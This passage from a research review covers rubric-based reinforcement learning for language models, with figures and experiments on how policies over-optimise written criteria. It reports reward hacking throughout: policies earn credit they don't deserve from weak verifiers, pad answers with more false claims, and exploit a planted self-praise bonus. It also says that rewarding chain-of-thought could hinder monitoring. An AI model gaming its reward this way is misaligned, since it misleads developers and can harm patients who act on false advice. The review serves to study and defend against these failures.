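| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria | 63.2 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The last two rows used the same grader and prompts, so the new criteria are the likely cause of the improvement. The comparison between rubrics and the plain judge is harder to interpret because the two used different grading models. Comparing pairs of responses also seems to help. When the same model wrote new criteria after reading one response at a time, the score on held-out rubrics was nearly as high, at 62.9, but the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1.

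Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum and that the rubric contains some of its terms with the right weights. The error in the policy gradient is then limited by the weight of the missing terms:

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \;\le\; C \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The constant *C* depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers this limit, but the result doesn't guarantee this for a criterion that isn't part of the true reward. A language model that writes new criteria at every step may well produce some that aren't.

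For long research reports, a rubric writer may also need facts that it doesn't have. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write reports with citations. Before training, their system searches the web for each question and writes a first set of criteria from what it finds. During training, a language model reads the policy's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For instance, if the policy starts copying its sources word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalise this.

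The system must then discard some criteria to limit the amount of grading. It drops any added criterion on which all the responses to a prompt get the same mark, and keeps those on which the marks vary most. A criterion that every response meets adds the same amount to every score, so dropping it has no immediate effect on GRPO, but it could matter later. Once the policy stops copying its sources, every response meets the criterion against copying, so the system may drop it. Nothing would then penalise copying until the system wrote a similar criterion again.

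DR Tulu's average score on four tests of long reports rose from 53.9 after imitation training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research, which is much more expensive, scored 64.9. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded correct formatting, searching and good citations, so the 11.7-point gain can't be attributed to the evolving criteria alone.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies changing criteria to the reasoning itself. One model solves mathematics problems and proposes criteria for its own chain of thought, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate verifier judges whether each attempt meets them. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer, across several attempts at the same problem. The model earns a reward for the share of its criteria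 that pass this test, which encourages it to replace those that every attempt already meets.

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for its reasoning. Correct answers therefore earn at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. Sheng and colleagues report better results on three sets of mathematics problems than with final-answer rewards alone.

The correlation test can be unreliable when there are few attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. A criterion that holds for three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and passes. A criterion unrelated to correctness that holds for four random attempts would pass 24% of the time. A criterion that favours an invalid shortcut can also pass if the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Because the criteria apply to the chain of thought, training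 on them could also make it harder to monitor.

### Arguments for criteria and the problem with adding them up

Supporters of rubrics argue that people can read and correct them. If a policy starts padding its answers, the developer can look for the criterion that rewards the padding and rewrite it, instead of collecting new comparisons. Mu and colleagues likewise value being able to update a safety rule without relabelling data. This advantage depends on someone reading the criteria, and nobody is likely to read 40,000 model-written rubrics or every criterion that a system adds during training. Even obvious mistakes can easily survive, as the question about immulcifiers shows.

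Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics are useful even where a key exists, because they can assess the reasoning as well as the answer. It cites work in which criteria penalised bad steps in mathematics that a final-answer reward would have accepted. In another study it cites, using rubrics for open questions and final-answer rewards for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

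A more basic objection is that adding up scores for separate criteria may not measure how good a response is. Suppose a medical answer is scored on two criteria, a correct diagnosis and a detailed treatment plan for the condition it names. A detailed plan makes the answer better if the diagnosis is right, but worse if it is wrong, because the patient may follow it. A fixed weight for the plan can't be positive in the first case and negative in the second. A developer could add a criterion for getting both right, but doing this for every pair of ten criteria would require 45 more.

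People's preferences can have this structure too. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a way to detect it by taking a person's ratings of separate qualities and looking for weights that would reproduce their choices between responses. If no such weights exist, a weighted sum can't represent that person's preferences. Giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for one score avoids this restriction, and it worked best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but a developer can no longer see exactly how each criterion affected the reward.

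Adding up criteria may also favour longer answers, since each extra point a response covers can earn credit. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-adjusted win rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while strong judges without it preferred the starting model's.

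## How written criteria are over-optimised in turn

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving its answers. The verifier may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet. Or the rubric may leave out something important, in which case even a perfect verifier would reward the wrong response. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these faults.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the verifier's marks and the panel's came from the marking. To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers also had the panel's models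 compare responses without seeing the rubric.

On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both but costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use weaker verifiers.

### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

The exploitation rate measures how much of a policy's newly earned credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

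$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*, *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. Because rejection must be unanimous, the measure probably misses some undeserved credit.

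| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments with learned reward models. Larger policies were no less prone to this. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

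The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise only because genuine improvements become rarer. Even so, by the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the policy's new credit.

HealthBench's physician-written criteria provided a partly independent check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its listed scores give 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Both policies still finished well above the starting model on this test.

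The researchers collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and used language models to sort them into three types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** A criterion requires at least three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepts several examples without explanations.
- **Missing content treated as present (34.6%).** A criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, and the verifier accepts the recommendation alone.
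- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** A criterion requires a specific claim, and the verifier accepts a related one. For example, one rubric asks for the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A verifier making this error might accept a general remark about pregnancy and blood volume.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better verifier seems to make the same kinds of error less often.

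Fan and Yoon tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses produced during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. If GPT-5.5 made the deletions correctly, removing the required content made surprisingly little difference, especially to GPT-4o-mini.

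In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks this requirement as met.

An error like this can reverse the direction of a policy update. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.2 of the first score is undeserved. The first response is 0.1 above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it. With the correct score of 0.5, it would be 0.05 below the new average, and GRPO would make it less likely.

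### A known bias added to the judge

In these experiments, one fallible model checks another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added an error themselves so that it would be easier to identify. A second judge looked for a chosen feature in each response, and the reward rose by 0.5 when the judge found it. The feature was particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of the response itself. This bias was large, since the researchers counted a score above 0.5 without the bonus as success.

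They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each feature on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

On the instruction-following data, exploitation began around step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Across the six runs, exploitation began sooner when the better responses early in training already tended to contain the exploited feature. Training may then reinforce that feature along with the qualities that made those responses good.

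The damage could outweigh the benefits of training. A policy trained on health conversations with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the starting model's 42.8, while one trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

### What the rubric leaves out

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced undeserved credit, but did not prevent the second fault. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

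| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Most of the rubrics' criteria reward a response for including something. When the researchers sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, those rewarding the presence of a fact, disclaimer or style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those rewarding the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble.

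Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. An accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10. If the policy adds two more of the facts and one false statement, the score rises to 7. Further false statements do not lower the score.

Training changed the policy as these weights would suggest. Its score on criteria for things to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on criteria for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

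The trained model was rated less accurate, but it seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The judges had no question-specific rubric, but they were still told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to base factual correctness largely on the number of false claims. A longer answer therefore gets a lower correctness rating even if the same proportion of its claims are false. Answers that met more of the criteria for things to include tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The additional false claims still matter, because a patient who acts on one could be harmed.

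On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. But the policy had not trained on these rubrics, and its responses to these prompts also lengthened less, so the smaller decline doesn't show that balanced rubrics would train a better policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation rests on correlations, since they did not change the weights and retrain to see whether quality improved. They also trained each configuration only once and relied on model judges throughout. In a separate test, the panel's models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but the judges and verifiers could still share errors.

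### A signal for when to stop

Having three frontier models mark every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The developer puts the rubric into the policy's prompt and samples several responses. The policy then calculates how probable each response is with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

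$$\Delta = \text{average over responses of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's writing without the rubric is more like its writing with it.

The method works because a model's answers often satisfy a rubric much better when the rubric is in its prompt. In medicine, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 when it had the rubric, whereas the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38 without it. Responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they were a stable target.

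In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's marks at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest mark. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it did not show when the policy stopped improving.

Stopping at the right time helped only slightly in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini. Across three policy sizes, the panel scored the checkpoint with the best gap at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint, and the one with the highest training reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

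The self-internalisation gap also can't detect omissions from the rubric, because its target is responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to stop a policy from relying on the same criteria at every step. At each training step, their method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward:

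$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here *s*ₖ is 1 if the verifier accepts criterion *k*, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept at this step. All responses to a prompt share the same selected criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The method needs no extra calls to the verifier.

Before GRPO rescales the advantages, dropout leaves their average direction unchanged and mainly adds noise, especially to responses whose lead comes from one criterion. Suppose two responses are each 2 points above their group's average. One gains all 2 points from a single criterion, and the other gains 0.5 from each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the standard deviation of the first response's lead is 1 and that of the second is 0.5. The noise might make the model slower to learn shortcuts that satisfy only one criterion, though the shortcuts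 still earn the same reward on average. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The tests were HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
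|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers cannot tell where the peak is.

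The medical result is also less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with 50% dropout, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 with the full rubric. The 3.1-point difference between those runs is larger than the 2-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

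Raising dropout to 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most scored even lower, at 27.0.

Near-duplicate criteria can weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the reward for tidy structure disappears 50% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Block Dropout raised the late gold score by a further 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

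Rubric Dropout mainly addresses verifier errors. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but the gold judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Rubric Dropout can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. Both tests use rubrics, so they don't show whether judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting policy.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

A rubric can cover the basic requirements and still give full marks to two responses of different quality. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters more as training proceeds, because more of the policy's responses come from the top of the reward's ranking.

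Their theory ranks responses from 0 to 1 by true quality and assumes that the proxy reward depends only on that quality. If the proxy rewards are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average true rank under the best policy with a KL penalty of strength β is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where *u* is the proxy reward and *q*(*u*) is the true rank of a response that receives it. The factor *e*^(*u*/β) gives by far the most weight to responses with high proxy rewards.

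For example, when β is 0.02, the policy is about 2.9 nats from its starting point. With a correct ranking, its average response is better than 98% of the starting policy's responses. If the proxy reverses the order of the worst nine-tenths of responses, the figure is still 97%. If it reverses only the order of the best tenth, the figure is 92%, and it falls towards 90% with further optimisation. This supports concentrating on the top of the ranking, but only when errors depend only on quality, which is not the case if padding gives one response a higher reward than another of equal quality.

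To refine a rubric, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two strong responses from other models and had it turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria. Their iterative version scores a pool of responses with the current rubric, compares the top two and repeats the process. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, with each set of rubrics. They then measured how often it beat Qwen3-8B, the much stronger reasoning version of the same model:

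| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The first and last rows differ clearly, but diversity alone helps only a little outside health. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies. This was deliberate, to keep the source of preferences the same, but it means the win rates may not match people's preferences.

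This method addresses the rubric's omissions, but it depends on the verifier to apply the new distinctions correctly. Finer criteria could give an error-prone verifier more chances to award undeserved credit.

### Requiring evidence for each criterion

MetaRubric (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) addresses undeserved credit most directly. It assigns each criterion three scores and counts only the lowest, so a response that never asks where the patient lives should get no credit for asking, even if the judge considers the criterion satisfied. The method gives the judge another chance to notice that the question is missing, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

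MetaRubric also makes criteria more precise. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate responses and a review finds that the original requirement is unchanged. During training on HealthBench, it revised 45.2% of the criteria. This corrects vague wording but doesn't add requirements that the rubric lacked. A separate factor can reduce the reward by up to half for irrelevant, incoherent or padded responses, which are some common problems that rubrics omit.

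In tests with a 4-billion-parameter policy, removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points. Keeping the criteria and their weights fixed lowered it by 3.17 points, so changing them seems to have helped more than the checks did.

A new policy trained with the final revised rubric from the start scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. The researchers suggest that criteria tailored to a policy's later mistakes are less useful early in training.

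MetaRubric's gains are also much smaller against stronger baselines than against ordinary GRPO. On PubMedQA, it led the best alternative training algorithm by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each configuration was run only once, so leads that small could be due to chance.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. One language model tries to write a bad response that satisfies every criterion. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row bring no change.

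For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired responses, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad response. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

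The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. It raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for *Chasing the Tail* and 18.2% for rubrics written directly. Because the win rate is adjusted for length, this suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from longer answers. The researchers call the improvement indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they did not track quality against reward during training.

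Even the directly written rubrics improved the policies here, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. Rubric length may partly explain the difference. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged between four and five criteria in one test, while the medical rubrics in the Rubric Dropout study, from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, had about 30. A long list rewards a policy for adding more material, but the studies also differ in their prompts and amount of training, and neither tested the effect of rubric length.

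RubricArmor addresses omissions and vague wording, but it can repair only the gaps that its attacking model finds. A policy trained for hundreds of steps produces far more responses than seven rounds of attacks, so it may find gaps that the attacks missed. The judge that confirms each fault can also be wrong, in which case the repair may add a bad criterion to the reward.
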